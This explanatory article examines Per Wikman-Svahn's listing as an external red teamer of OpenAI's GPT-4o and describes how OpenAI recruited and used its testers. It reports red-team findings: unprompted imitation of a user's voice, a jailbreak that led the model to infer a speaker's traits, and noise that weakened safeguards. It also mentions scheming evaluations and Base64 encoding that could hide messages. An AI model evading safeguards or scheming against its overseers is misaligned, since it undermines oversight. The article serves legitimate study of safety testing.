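# Per Wikman-Svahn as an external red teamer for OpenAI's GPT-4o

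## Who Per Wikman-Svahn is and what the system card says about him

OpenAI thanks Per Wikman-Svahn by name as one of the outside testers of its AI model GPT-4o in the model's system card, a safety report. A philosopher of risk with the same name works at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. They are very probably the same person, although neither OpenAI nor KTH has said so.

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a single neural network that takes in any combination of text, audio, images and video and produces text, audio and images. It responds to speech in about a third of a second on average, close to the pace of human conversation.

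The safety report is a system card, a developer's public account of a model's abilities, risks, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), dated 8 August, lists Wikman-Svahn in its closing credits under "Red Teamers", in alphabetical order between Patrick Caughey and Piyalitt Ittichaiwong. A version posted in October with the same title also includes the name.

Red teaming is structured testing in which people or programs probe an AI system for harmful behaviour, weaknesses and unexpected abilities. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024), an OpenAI white paper, distinguishes manual red teaming, in which people write the prompts, from automated red teaming, in which other AI models or templates generate them. OpenAI uses both, sometimes together. An internal red team is made up of the developer's own staff. An external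 red teamer is someone from outside whom the developer invites to do this testing, and may be an expert in a relevant field who has never attacked a computer system.

### What the acknowledgement establishes

In the credits, OpenAI thanks its testers as a group for having "informed our risk assessments as well as the System Card output". Because OpenAI ran the testing, its inclusion of Wikman-Svahn's name is good evidence of participation, but weak evidence of anything more. The list doesn't give anyone's affiliation, field, task, findings, hours or test phase, of which there were four. Elsewhere the card names the testers' fields of expertise, from chemistry to child safety, but only for the group as a whole. Ahmad and colleagues say developers may choose to disclose testers' backgrounds and focus areas, so OpenAI could have listed them for each person.

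Wikman-Svahn is 75th in the list of 97 individual names. The card gives the number of external red teamers as "more than 100", and OpenAI does not explain the difference. Some testers may have preferred to stay anonymous (one entry reads only "Alexa W"), or the larger figure may include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Virtue AI, which the card credits separately. The gap is small, but it means that the list probably doesn't name everyone who tested the model.

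OpenAI adds that taking part is "not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI or OpenAI's policies". The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses almost the same wording, so the disclaimer is not a sign that Wikman-Svahn, or any other tester of GPT-4o, had reservations. His being listed doesn't show that he supported the release either. He is not among the testers listed in the earlier report, though at least two people, Ciel Qi and Sara Kingsley, are on both lists.

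### The link to KTH

The identification rests mainly on the name. The combination of "Per" and this double surname is unusual, and the card spells the surname with a hyphen, as the philosopher does in his papers, although KTH's own pages omit it. His expertise also makes him a plausible recruit. However, two online profiles of him do not mention OpenAI. His university profile, KTH's *Per Wikman Svahn*, lists 26 publications, two memberships and ten courses. SRPoiSE's *Per Wikman-Svahn*, a biography on the site of a consortium for socially engaged philosophy of science and engineering, credits him with research into "emerging technologies and autonomous systems".

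Confidentiality may explain part of the silence. Sherwood News reports that OpenAI's red teamers usually sign non-disclosure agreements covering certain specifics of the vulnerabilities they observe. Such an agreement could well keep a tester from describing what he found. It explains less well why the role is missing from a professional profile, since OpenAI had already published the names. But academics leave short consulting jobs off their web pages for many reasons, so the omission hardly counts against the identification.

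Wikman-Svahn has given no known public account of the testing. His one known public statement on AI is a set of rules for students in the Swedish syllabus for his autumn 2024 course on the philosophy of risk, KTH's *Kurs-PM för AK2004 Riskfilosofi* (2024). Students may use AI tools for their preparatory assignments if this helps them learn, and they are responsible for whatever they hand in. He names three tools that he sometimes uses himself, Google's NotebookLM, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. He also warns that students who let an AI do the writing may miss what they would learn by putting things in their own words. The rules show that he was at ease with such tools three months after the system card came out, but they include no view on how dangerous the tools are. The course's reading list has nothing on AI.

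### From radiation doses to rising seas

Wikman-Svahn studied in Linköping, worked as an engineer for a few years and grew more interested in social questions, he says in *He examines adaptations in society to climate change*, an interview with his university, KTH. He earned his doctorate in philosophy there in 2012 with a dissertation on radiation protection and its ethics.

His first publications were also about radiation. A 2004 paper dealt with "trivial risks", and in 2006 he and two colleagues, Martin Peterson and Sven Ove Hansson, proposed a formal way to evaluate dose distributions, which describe how exposure is spread across a group of people. The ethical difficulty is that a rule that minimises total harm may let a few people bear most of it, while a rule that protects each individual may cost more or leave total harm higher. The title of a chapter he wrote in 2008 refers to the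 shift from the first approach to the second.

After his doctorate he moved to the Swedish Defence Research Agency, where he began to work on climate risks, and since 2015 he has worked on climate adaptation projects at KTH. Much of this work concerns decisions under deep uncertainty, where nobody can put well-founded probabilities on the possible outcomes. His main case is sea-level rise. A town that builds a railway or a district near the coast commits itself for a century or more, and the sea level by then depends on emissions, politics and how the climate responds. Building for the worst case today usually looks too expensive. A flexible plan that the town can extend later is cheaper, but he and his colleagues found that Swedish planning law leaves little room for one.

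In workshops, the researchers take municipal officials through possible scenarios. Officials tend to react with relief, he told KTH, because pretending that there is less uncertainty than there is leaves "something gnawing in there". He has also worked on worst-case scenarios, including in a 2015 study he co-wrote on how badly antibiotic resistance could hit Sweden. In September 2023 he gave the public lecture that Swedish universities require for the title of docent, a senior academic qualification. KTH's *Docent lecture* (2023) lists its subject as values, uncertainty and "black swans", meaning uncertain, uncommon or surprising risks.

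Two of his older publications are closer to AI. In 2010 he and five co-authors published *Assessing socially disruptive technological change*, and in 2014 he and three co-authors published a paper that used scenarios to devise future robot systems for civil protection. Both appeared years before today's language models and don't make him a specialist in testing them.

### How value judgements enter a risk assessment

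A value judgement is a judgement about what matters or how bad an outcome is, rather than about what is the case. Red teamers make value judgements too, such as when they grade a risk as low, medium or high, which Ahmad and colleagues mention as a common part of a tester's records. Wikman-Svahn has worked on value judgements in climate science, mostly as part of a group. *The value of values in climate science* (Pulkkinen, Undorf and colleagues, 2022) is a short comment in *Nature Climate Change* that came out of a workshop he helped organise. Karoliina Pulkkinen wrote most of the text.

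The fullest treatment is Undorf, Pulkkinen and colleagues (2022), *How do value-judgements enter model-based assessments of climate sensitivity?*, where he is the third of four authors. Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled from its pre-industrial level. The paper examines five steps in the way scientists, until recently, estimated it from computer models, and finds choices at every step that evidence alone does not settle. Some of these choices depend on epistemic values, the qualities that scientists prize in good science, such as simplicity or accuracy, and others depend on moral, political or social values.

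1. Choosing the question. Governments commissioned many of the assessments because they were worried about warming.
2. Building the models. Better modelling of dust helps forecasts for the Caribbean, and better modelling of soot helps forecasts of the Indian monsoon. A team that puts one first serves some people before others.
3. Deriving a sensitivity from each model. The standard method generally gives a lower figure than letting the model run until temperatures settle. A preference for it may reflect more concern for the next century or two than for the distant future.
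4. Combining the models. Scientists can count all models equally or give some more weight, and can publish now or wait for better data.
5. Publishing the result. Scientists decide which part of the range of uncertainty to put in front of readers.

The fifth step is the easiest to work through with numbers. In 2013 the United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC, judged that climate sensitivity was "likely" (a probability of at least 66 percent) between 1.5 and 4.5°C and "very unlikely" (at most 10 percent) above 6°C. A summary could give only the range from 1.5 to 4.5°C, or it could add that there is up to a one in ten chance of more than 6°C, which would be a catastrophe. Both summaries are accurate and rest on the same evidence, but a coastal planner who reads only the first will probably build lower.

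Undorf and colleagues write that some scientists fear talk of extreme outcomes will sound alarmist and reduce public trust in science, though this fear may be mistaken. Others want officials to have what they need to act. The paper quotes the climate scientist Rowan Sutton, who complained that phrases like "very unlikely" lead policymakers to largely ignore such possibilities. Wikman-Svahn had already taken the second view years earlier. His 2013 slides advised climate scientists to ask "What are the risks of being wrong?" and to explore the dangerous end of the probability distribution, because some decision-makers find that information very useful.

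A calculation that is not in the paper shows why the probability alone cannot determine whether to prepare. Let *p* be the probability of more than six degrees of warming, *H* the harm if that happens to a society that did not prepare, and *W* the waste if society prepares and it does not happen. The expected loss is *pH* from ignoring the possibility and (1 − *p*)*W* from preparing, so ignoring it is better only when *p* is smaller than *W*/(*H* + *W*). Two people who agree that the probability is one in ten can therefore reach different decisions because they disagree about how bad the two mistakes are. Someone who thinks the harm is four times as bad as the waste has a threshold of one in five and can ignore the possibility, while someone who thinks it is nineteen times as bad has a threshold of one in twenty and cannot.

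How much evidence is enough depends partly on the consequences of error, an idea philosophers call inductive risk. Wikman-Svahn's students read the philosopher Heather Douglas's 2000 paper on the subject. Undorf and colleagues give the example of a 2007 study that reported a very low climate sensitivity. Other scientists quickly examined it and found flaws in the method. Undorf and colleagues consider this extra scrutiny legitimate, because a wrong figure at either extreme could do a great deal of damage. They also acknowledge that if surprising results regularly face harder checks than expected ones, or stay unpublished, the literature as a whole will be biased towards what scientists already believed.

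The opposing view is the value-free ideal, which in its strict form holds that social values should play no part in justifying scientific findings. Its defenders can answer the six-degree example by saying that scientists should report the probabilities and leave the threshold to politicians. That would take the last decision out of the scientists' hands, but not the earlier ones. Somebody still has to decide which probabilities to calculate, which to publish and how to word them, and the probabilities come from models whose builders had to choose what to improve first. Undorf and colleagues conclude that keeping social values out is at least difficult, and in many cases neither possible nor desirable. They also think that values corrupt research when they push it towards a conclusion fixed in advance.

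They are less sure about the remedy. Weighing the consequences of error works best at the beginning and end of an assessment, where people can foresee the effects of a choice. It may be hopeless for choices deep inside a model, since a programmer who settled a numerical detail decades ago could not have known how it would affect today's estimates. Running the model again with other settings helps only in part, because someone must choose which settings to try. Openness can also mislead readers if they learn what a model-builder cared about and misjudge how it changed the result.

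## How OpenAI recruited outside experts, and where ethics and risk fitted in

OpenAI's testers did not have to be specialists in AI. In its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), the company uses "expert" for people whose expertise draws on "a range of domain knowledge and lived experiences". It repeats this definition in its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), a submission to the US standards agency. One use of red teaming it describes there is checking how well an image-reading version of GPT-4 works for people with low vision. Someone with poor eyesight may notice problems that an engineer would miss. A philosopher of risk would more likely qualify through domain knowledge, provided that OpenAI considered the domain relevant.

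### From private invitations to an open call

OpenAI has used outside testers for its major launches since 2022, starting with the image generator DALL-E 2, according to Ahmad and colleagues. The DALL-E 2 testers found "visual synonyms", a kind of prompt that got sexually explicit pictures past the system's defences, which OpenAI strengthened before release.

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, the month the model finished training, and eventually engaged more than 50 people, whom it approached itself. Paul Röttger, co-founder of a company that detects toxic content, told Smith (2023) in the interview *'The risk surface is massive'* that OpenAI contacted him that autumn. Murgia (2023) spoke to more than a dozen of the testers for the *Financial Times* article *OpenAI's red team*. Most of them earned about $100 an hour, and testers worked between 10 and 40 hours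 each, or $1,000 to $4,000 at that rate.

OpenAI admitted that this way of recruiting had introduced biases. It had chosen people for their research or experience in areas it already considered risky, so most had advanced degrees or had worked in industry. They typically had ties to countries such as the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. OpenAI thought this had probably affected how the testers interpreted risks and how they probed the model's politics and values. It also thought the selection favoured risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. Murgia reports that the only African tester was Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi.

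The open call for the OpenAI Red Teaming Network followed in September 2023. OpenAI wanted a standing pool of experts to draw on at any stage of a model's development, instead of making a new selection before each big launch. In the call, OpenAI asked for:

- demonstrated expertise or experience in a relevant field
- a passion for improving AI safety
- no conflicts of interest
- diverse backgrounds, including from traditionally underrepresented groups
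- geographic diversity
- fluency in more than one language.

OpenAI also listed technical ability among its criteria but marked it "not required", and applicants did not need experience with AI. The emphasis on geography and languages looks like a response to the narrowness of the GPT-4 group, though OpenAI did not present it as one. A Swedish academic would have added a country and a language to the group, but not a new kind of educational background.

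Members could work as little as five hours a year, and OpenAI would choose whom to contact for each project. It promised to pay them for project work but gave no rate, so the GPT-4 figure may not apply. Members could also discuss general red-teaming practices with one another between projects.

Network members remained free to publish their own research and take other work, but not necessarily to disclose what they learned while testing. OpenAI warned that projects often came with non-disclosure agreements or could stay confidential indefinitely, and elsewhere in the same call it said without qualification that members work under such agreements.

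Applications closed on 1 December 2023, and in an earlier version of the page OpenAI said it aimed to tell applicants the outcome by the end of the year. This timing fits GPT-4o well, since outside testing of the model began in early March 2024. That month Lama Ahmad, who led OpenAI's red teaming, introduced the new network to members of the company's discussion forum at a virtual event. Wikman-Svahn may well have joined through the call, but no known source confirms this.

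### How OpenAI puts a group of testers together

Who joins a test group depends on what OpenAI wants to find out. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI staff choose the first areas to test, because they have seen the early results and know what the model is likely to be able to do. They consider how people will use it, which kinds of content caused trouble before, and current events, with OpenAI citing the many elections of 2024 as an example.

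Ideally, each testing area starts with a hypothesis about who or what might harm whom. OpenAI then looks for people who suit those areas, and may also vary the group by profession, education, age, gender, location and language. For GPT-4, it prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the possibility that a model might act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, a later image generator, experience with misleading pictures and biased portrayals of people mattered more.

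Ahmad and colleagues write that external testers help to make the planned testing areas more specific or to broaden them, based on their expertise or on what they find. OpenAI often gives them open-ended instructions for exploratory work. This leaves some room for a scholar from a field that nobody at the company had considered, but OpenAI must first select that scholar for the group.

The testers' languages and countries were especially important for GPT-4o because people would talk to it. The *GPT-4o System Card* reports that the testers spoke 45 languages between them and represented 29 countries. The range of accents in their recordings also helped OpenAI build tests of whether the model treats speakers alike. Wikman-Svahn teaches in Swedish and publishes in English, so his language and location, as well as his research, may have counted in his favour.

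### The fields OpenAI listed

In the 2023 call, OpenAI listed 26 fields of interest. A footnote in the *GPT-4o System Card* lists the same fields in the same order as the testers' self-reported areas of expertise. They include sciences such as chemistry and physics, professions such as law and healthcare, and narrow specialities such as steganography (hiding messages inside other material). The list does not include philosophy, ethics or risk analysis.

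OpenAI probably gave the testers a list of labels to choose from, perhaps on the network's application form, since a hundred people describing their expertise in their own words would be unlikely to arrive at the same 26 labels in the same order. If so, this would be modest evidence that many of the GPT-4o testers came through the network. It would also mean that a philosopher of risk had to pick the closest label, which might have been "Fairness and Bias" or "Alignment", the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Someone who studies decisions might also have chosen economics or psychology.

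The lists therefore have no separate category for scholars of ethics or risk, but that doesn't mean OpenAI had no use for them. OpenAI described the fields in its call as "not limited to" those named, and the footnote in the system card begins its list with "including". For the earlier GPT-4 tests, OpenAI named 13 main areas of expertise, which included biological and nuclear risks but not risk analysis in general, yet Murgia found risk analysts among the testers.

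Ahmad and colleagues also raise ethical questions under other headings, such as bias and fairness, where they suggest asking whether a model that helped decide who gets a job, a place in education or a loan would treat people differently by race or religion. Their general question about who would suffer a harm is close to the one Wikman-Svahn worked on in radiation protection.

Röttger faced a different ethical problem when he tested GPT-4. He told Smith that a recruitment message for a terrorist group was an easy case, but that he and others talked most about content that is "awful but lawful". Deciding whether a model should produce such material requires a value judgement, whatever the tester's field, but OpenAI makes the final decision. Ahmad and colleagues explain that when no existing policy covers a finding, teams must decide whether to write a new policy or change how the model should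 behave.

Risk analysis is harder to place. Risk analysts usually want to know how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. OpenAI told the standards agency that red teaming on its own can measure neither, because it aims to cover many kinds of risk instead of examining one in depth. A tester who finds one dangerous answer has shown that the model can produce it, but not how often ordinary users would see it or how much damage it would do.

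A risk specialist could still help by asking how much the model adds to existing risks. If a search engine already provides the same dangerous instructions, the model adds little unless it makes them quicker to find or easier for a beginner to follow. OpenAI applied this reasoning in a separate study of biological threats. It gave half the participants only the internet and other existing sources, gave the other half GPT-4 as well, and found that the model provided at most a mild advantage. The study needed a control group and outside biosecurity experts to grade the results, which a volunteer working five hours a year could not supply.

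### Other people on the list

A few of the other listed testers show the mix of backgrounds, though the evidence for who they are varies. Sara Kingsley is the academic whose identification is most certain. Murgia interviewed her as a tester of GPT-4 and described her as a doctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who studied online labour markets and the effects of technology on work. Kingsley suggested that companies should display the risks of their models "like a nutrition label". She had worked for OpenAI before the network existed, so if she is the Kingsley listed for GPT-4o, at least one GPT-4o tester first came to the company by another route. Wikman-Svahn could also have received a direct invitation.

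Vincent Nestler is probably the cybersecurity academic of that name at California State University, San Bernardino. According to his university profile, *Vincent Nestler, Ph. D*, he directs its Center for Cyber & AI and teaches ethical hacking, in which students learn to break into systems to protect them. His field closely fits red teaming, but the match rests on the name.

Another tester, Lee Elkin, shares his name with a philosopher who has worked on risk. The University of Hong Kong's staff page *Lee Elkin* lists the philosopher as a post-doctoral fellow, and his entry in the department's staff listing dates from 12 October 2023, while OpenAI's call was open. He has written about how to reason cautiously when experts disagree, in response to the philosopher Martin Peterson, one of Wikman-Svahn's co-authors on radiation doses. If both identifications are right, OpenAI had at least two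 philosophers of risk among its testers, which would make Wikman-Svahn's presence look less like an accident. But "Lee Elkin" is a much less distinctive name than "Per Wikman-Svahn", and no known source connects the philosopher with OpenAI.

The security company ControlPlane has confirmed that its employee Torin van den Bulk took part. On *OpenAI*, a page advertising its services, the company reports that he tested GPT-4o and three later OpenAI products: Operator, o3-mini and Deep Research. The page links to the Red Teaming Network but doesn't explain how he was recruited. No tester on the list is known to have given a first-hand account of being recruited for GPT-4o.

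### Recruitment since GPT-4o

OpenAI kept using individual testers after 2024. When it evaluated GPT-4o's image generation in March 2025, "external, manual red teaming" was one of its three sources of prompts (OpenAI, 2025). In its notice that the call had closed, OpenAI said it might reopen applications "in the near future", but it is unclear whether it did or how people can now apply.

OpenAI later recruited some experts for a single subject. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts, a larger group than it listed for GPT-4o. These experts had clinical experience and helped ChatGPT recognise distress and respond with care, so they shaped its behaviour as well as looking for faults.

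OpenAI has turned to organisations to test for other dangers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, and OpenAI describes this as a continuing collaboration not tied to one launch. The company also planned to hire red-teaming organisations to test for cyberattack risks, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*.

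OpenAI also automates some of this testing. By July 2026 it had built GPT-Red, a language model that automatically looks for weaknesses in other models, according to *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), a notice from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In 2024, Ahmad and colleagues had expected automation to let human testers concentrate on the areas where they add most. They also expected those testers to need more expertise, because the more advanced a model's answers on a subject are, the more a person has to know to judge whether they are dangerous.

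## What the testers did and what OpenAI reported

OpenAI asked its outside testers to explore what GPT-4o could do, look for new risks and try to defeat the safeguards the company was still building. Speech was the main concern. *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), OpenAI's launch announcement, explains that ChatGPT's existing voice mode chained three models together. One model turned the user's speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and another model read the reply aloud. GPT-4o processes the sound directly, so it can pick up a speaker's tone and laugh or sing in reply, but it can also go wrong in ways that a text model cannot.

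### From a tester's notes to a safeguard

According to Ahmad and colleagues, red teamers usually record a finding by writing down the prompt and the response, or the whole conversation, along with the type of problem, a risk level and their reasons for choosing that level. They sometimes report responses that aren't dangerous, such as when a model works less well for some people than for others or behaves in a way users would dislike.

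After a round of testing, OpenAI staff check whether an existing policy covers each example and whether the model broke it. They can then train the model to behave differently or add a filter that blocks certain requests or answers. They can also turn the finding into an automated test that measures how often the problem occurs.

To build such a test, OpenAI starts with the testers' prompts and may use a language model to write many more like them. It runs the new model on the whole set, and people or software grade each answer, for example by whether the model refused. With DALL-E 3, testers had found gaps in the safeguards against misleading pictures and images of self-harm. OpenAI used GPT-4 to write more prompts based on theirs and to check whether the system refused or rewrote the bad ones. Staff can easily repeat a test like this on every later version.

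OpenAI adapted many of the GPT-4o tests from written tests it already had, rather than from red teamers' work. It converted the written tests to speech with Voice Engine, its system for generating voices, and mostly graded a transcript of the model's answer rather than the audio. OpenAI acknowledges in the *GPT-4o System Card* that synthetic speech may not capture intonation, background noise or people talking over each other.

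This was a serious gap, because internal and external testers found that noise, echoes, poor recordings and interruptions could weaken the model's safeguards. OpenAI called this evidence anecdotal and gave no figures. It listed the problem among those whose safeguards were at an early stage or still in development.

### Four phases of testing

Outside testers worked from early March to late June 2024. They tested a series of checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of its training, and later tested candidates for release.

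| Phase | Testers | Version | Input | Output | Conversation | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints | Audio, text | Audio, text | Single exchange | Internal tool |
| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early safeguards | Audio, images, text | Audio, text | Single and multiple exchanges | Internal tool |
| 3 | 65 | Checkpoints and candidates with improved safeguards | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text | Multiple exchanges | Internal tool |
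| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Audio, video | Audio | Multiple exchanges in real time | Voice mode in the iPhone app |

Ahmad and colleagues write that testing an early model without safeguards shows the developer the underlying risk and leaves room for unexpected findings, but the results may be out of date once the model changes. Such models are also harder to use. With a nearly finished model, testers can attack the safeguards much as users would encounter them, but the developer has less time to make changes. In the last phase, the testers talked to GPT-4o through the app and used the internal tool only to review and label their conversations.

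The four phases had 170 places in total, and OpenAI does not say how many people took part in more than one. If there were about 100 testers, as the list of names suggests, each took part in 1.7 phases on average. At most 40 different people took part in the first two phases, so most testers must have joined in the third or fourth. Wikman-Svahn therefore probably worked only on later versions, which already had safeguards, but he could have taken part in any phase.

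### What was already public

OpenAI released GPT-4o to the public on 13 May 2024, about six weeks before this testing ended. ChatGPT users could send it text and images, and it answered in text. Software developers could do the same through the API, which connects the model to their own programs. OpenAI held back the audio because it presented "a variety of novel risks". For text and images, OpenAI later reported that it had found no risks beyond those it had described for earlier models.

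OpenAI said that more than 70 outside experts had tested the model by the day of the launch, and that "extended red team access" would start that day. The first two phases could not have included that many testers, so the third had probably begun. At least some of the final total of more than 100 testers must have joined after the text version was released.

OpenAI had planned to give the new voice mode to a small group of paying users in late June. On 25 June it delayed the release by a month, partly to improve the model's ability to "detect and refuse certain content", as 9to5Google (2024) reported. Outside testing was ending at the time, but OpenAI did not link the delay to anything the testers had found. A few users got the voice mode by accident that week. Simon Willison's blog post *Accidental GPT-4o voice preview* (2024) describes one user's recording of it telling a spooky story with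 thunder in the background.

OpenAI began the planned release to a small group on 30 July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out advanced Voice Mode and no, it won't sound like ScarJo* (2024). The testers had therefore finished their four phases about a month before OpenAI deliberately let ordinary users speak to the model. This order was much better than for the text version, which was public for more than a third of the testing period.

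Outside testing of the GPT-4o API was still going on when OpenAI published the system card on 8 August. Developers had been using text and images through the API since May, but OpenAI had promised audio only to a small group of trusted partners. The continuing tests were probably about audio, though OpenAI doesn't specify this. OpenAI also says that its account of the risks concentrates on ChatGPT, so the results below may not hold for other companies' products built on the model.

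### The imitated voice

In rare cases, GPT-4o imitated the user's voice without being asked. The web version of the *GPT-4o System Card* includes a recording in which the model exclaims "No!" and continues the sentence in a voice like the red teamer's. The old chain of three models could hardly have done this, because the model that wrote the reply received the user's words only as text.

OpenAI linked some of the cases to very short, often inaudible messages from the user, such as a cough or the noise inside a car. A fraudster could use the same ability deliberately to impersonate someone. Ahmad and colleagues add that the unintended change of voice was a fault in the product, since users expect the assistant to keep the same voice.

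Ahmad and colleagues credit red teaming with the discovery and use it to illustrate the value of outside testers. In the text of the system card, OpenAI writes only that it observed the behaviour "during testing". The caption to the recording supports the white paper's account, since it shows that at least one case involved a red teamer. OpenAI does not identify the red teamer or say in which phase this happened.

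To address the problem, OpenAI trained the model on examples in which the correct answer was always in an approved voice, recorded with actors, so that the model would keep to that voice. VentureBeat quotes the company as saying that the first public version had four such voices. OpenAI also added a classifier, a separate program that compares the model's speech with the approved voice as the model speaks. If they don't match, the system stops the answer and ends the conversation.

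The red teamers' discovery may not have led to the first measure, because OpenAI had already announced on 13 May that it would allow only preset voices at launch. It also knew about the danger of copied voices from its work on Voice Engine. Ahmad and colleagues say only that data from red teaming "informed the development" of the safeguards and of tests for departures from the approved voice.

OpenAI tested the classifier on other preset voices, on human speech and on clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt. For English, it reports a recall of 1.0, meaning the classifier caught every wrong voice, and a precision of 0.96, meaning about 4% of its alarms were false. For other languages, recall was also 1.0 and precision was 0.95.

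False alarms could be far more common in ordinary use, because precision depends on the share of test clips with a wrong voice. If half of the test clips had one, these scores would mean that the classifier stopped about 4 percent of the normal clips by mistake. At that rate, if the model used a wrong voice in one of every thousand real conversations, the classifier would end about 42 normal conversations for each one it was right to stop. OpenAI does not publish the mix of clips it used, so the real rate is unknown, but it admits the system may cut off more conversations than necessary when people speak languages other than English.

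OpenAI also used the testers' recordings, which included many languages, to find differences in how well the classifier worked across languages. Its published figure for languages other than English comes from a sample of roughly the world's 20 most widely spoken languages, while the testers spoke 45. Swedish is not among the 20 largest, so the figure is little guide to how well the classifier would work for a Swedish speaker. OpenAI still described the imitation as a weakness of the model, but rated the remaining risk as minimal because the classifier catches it.

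### What else the red teamers found

Red teamers got GPT-4o to repeat false information aloud and to make up conspiracy theories. Text models could already generate such content, but the testers worried that people would find it more convincing when spoken, especially if a user told the model to speak with emotion. OpenAI responded by citing its own persuasion study, in which it rated the voice as low risk. That study measured changes in political preferences, not whether people believe a conspiracy theory they hear, so it covers only part of the testers' concern.

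They also noticed that the model sometimes spoke languages other than English with a foreign accent. OpenAI accepted that this could point to a bias towards certain accents and to weaker performance outside English, but reported no measurements. It also tested how the model responds to people with different accents, using 27 voices from many countries, all speaking English. The model did slightly but not significantly worse with these voices than with OpenAI's own preset voices, and its refusals did not vary with the speaker.

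OpenAI says that in early testing, some red teamers and members of its own staff spoke to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, and quotes one example, "This is our last day together". The company considered these cases harmless in themselves but wanted research over longer periods and with more varied users. A few months of testing by invited experts could not show how people would feel after a year of daily conversation.

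The scientists in the group looked for useful abilities as well as dangers. One found that GPT-4o could follow research-level quantum physics and called it "a more intelligent brainstorming partner". Others saw it work with specialised scientific software and unusual data formats. It could recognise some protein families from a picture, but it often misread scientific terms and made errors with multi-panel figures.

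OpenAI does not name the person behind any finding, including the physicist it quotes, so nobody can tell whether Wikman-Svahn made any of them.

### How far the safeguards improved

OpenAI gives before-and-after scores for two problems with speech. One is that a model might recognise a private person from their voice, which could expose them to surveillance. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to identify a speaker by voice but still name the source of a famous quotation. If someone reads out "four score and seven years ago", the model should answer Abraham Lincoln, whoever is speaking.

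The other problem is that a model might draw conclusions about people from how they sound. OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to refuse to infer traits that can't be determined from a voice, such as intelligence or religion, and to answer cautiously about traits that a listener could plausibly hear, such as an accent. The web version of the card includes a recording from early red teaming in which a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, led the model to attribute such a trait to a speaker.

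| What the model should do | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to identify a speaker by voice | 83% | 98% |
| Identify the source of a famous quotation | 70% | 83% |
| Refuse or answer cautiously about a speaker's traits | 60% | 84% |

OpenAI made these measurements itself and does not give the number of questions. The model's failure rate in refusing to identify speakers fell from 17% to 2%. The released model still mishandled about one in six questions about a speaker's traits. OpenAI combined questions about traits such as intelligence and accent in one score, so readers cannot tell whether the model was guessing at people's intelligence or merely being too blunt about their accents.

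OpenAI also checked whether the model gave forbidden answers more often in speech than in writing. The two versions of its card carry the same date but give different figures. In the PDF, 95 percent of written answers and 93 percent of spoken ones were safe, while on the web page the figures are 99 and 100 percent. OpenAI does not explain the difference. In both versions the gap between speech and writing is small, which supports OpenAI's conclusion that most of what the model had learned about refusing carried over to speech.

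These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because in July 2026 OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o-era model that ran ChatGPT's voice mode (Willison, *Introducing GPT-Live*, 2026).

### The assessments by METR and Apollo Research

In the system card, OpenAI also describes work by two outside organisations, separately from the red teaming. Both assessed GPT-4o, but not its voice, after the text version was public. They ran set tasks instead of searching freely for faults.

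METR, which measures how well AI systems can carry out long tasks on their own, tested GPT-4o on tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity. According to the PDF, METR used 86 tasks and found no significant increase in these abilities over GPT-4. The web page puts the number at 77 and omits that conclusion.

Apollo Research studies scheming, which it defines as an AI system pursuing a goal by gaming the people or controls that oversee it. It concluded that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, because the model reasoned well about other people's beliefs when answering questions but poorly about itself and others when it had to act.

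## Whether expert testing of this kind is independent scrutiny

METR and Apollo Research each reached a conclusion about GPT-4o under their own names. OpenAI later described such third-party assessments as open-ended work in which outside teams use their own methods to judge what a model can do. The individual red teamers had a more limited role, reporting examples and opinions to OpenAI, which drew the conclusions.

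Testers can be independent in some respects but not others, depending on who chose them, who set the scope of the tests, who could publish the results, who set the threshold for acceptable risk, and who decided on release.

### Who controlled the GPT-4o tests

OpenAI chose the individual testers, including those who had applied through the open call.

The testers had some influence over the scope. OpenAI's staff set the first priorities but left the GPT-4o testers room to explore. Ahmad and colleagues give sample questions and say that red teamers "should help shape these".

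OpenAI published the only known report of what GPT-4o's external red teamers found. Its testers usually sign non-disclosure agreements.

OpenAI also set the threshold for acceptable risk in its Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for rating severe dangers. OpenAI does not release a model rated high risk until safeguards bring the rating down to medium. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the ratings. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, left the release decision to OpenAI's leadership, allowed the board to reverse it, and gave outside testers no vote.

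The red teamers were more like paid advisers than auditors. They could tell OpenAI about problems, but they had no power to delay the launch and usually couldn't take their concerns to the public.

### OpenAI's case for outsiders

Ahmad and colleagues argue that outsiders know things the company's staff don't, for example about regional politics, law or medicine. Scientists helped OpenAI judge how well its o1 models could write protocols for biology experiments. Testers of GPT-4 found that it could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which led OpenAI to study whether one model could encrypt a message for another to read.

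The white paper also argues that independent experts reduce "real or perceived conflicts of interest" and so make the results easier to trust. This is partly true. A visiting academic has less to gain from a launch than an employee who owns shares. But OpenAI pays the testers and decides whether to invite them again, so a tester who wants more work has a reason to soften criticism. There is no evidence that this affected anyone's reports on GPT-4o.

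Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge several limits:

- Results date quickly, because developers keep changing their models after testing.
- The work is expensive, and smaller organisations may not be able to afford it.
- Testers have to think like attackers and deal with harmful material, which can cause psychological harm, especially to people from marginalised groups. OpenAI recommends mental health support, fair pay and informed consent.
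- Early access can give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business.
- A newly found way around a safeguard can help criminals if it becomes public.

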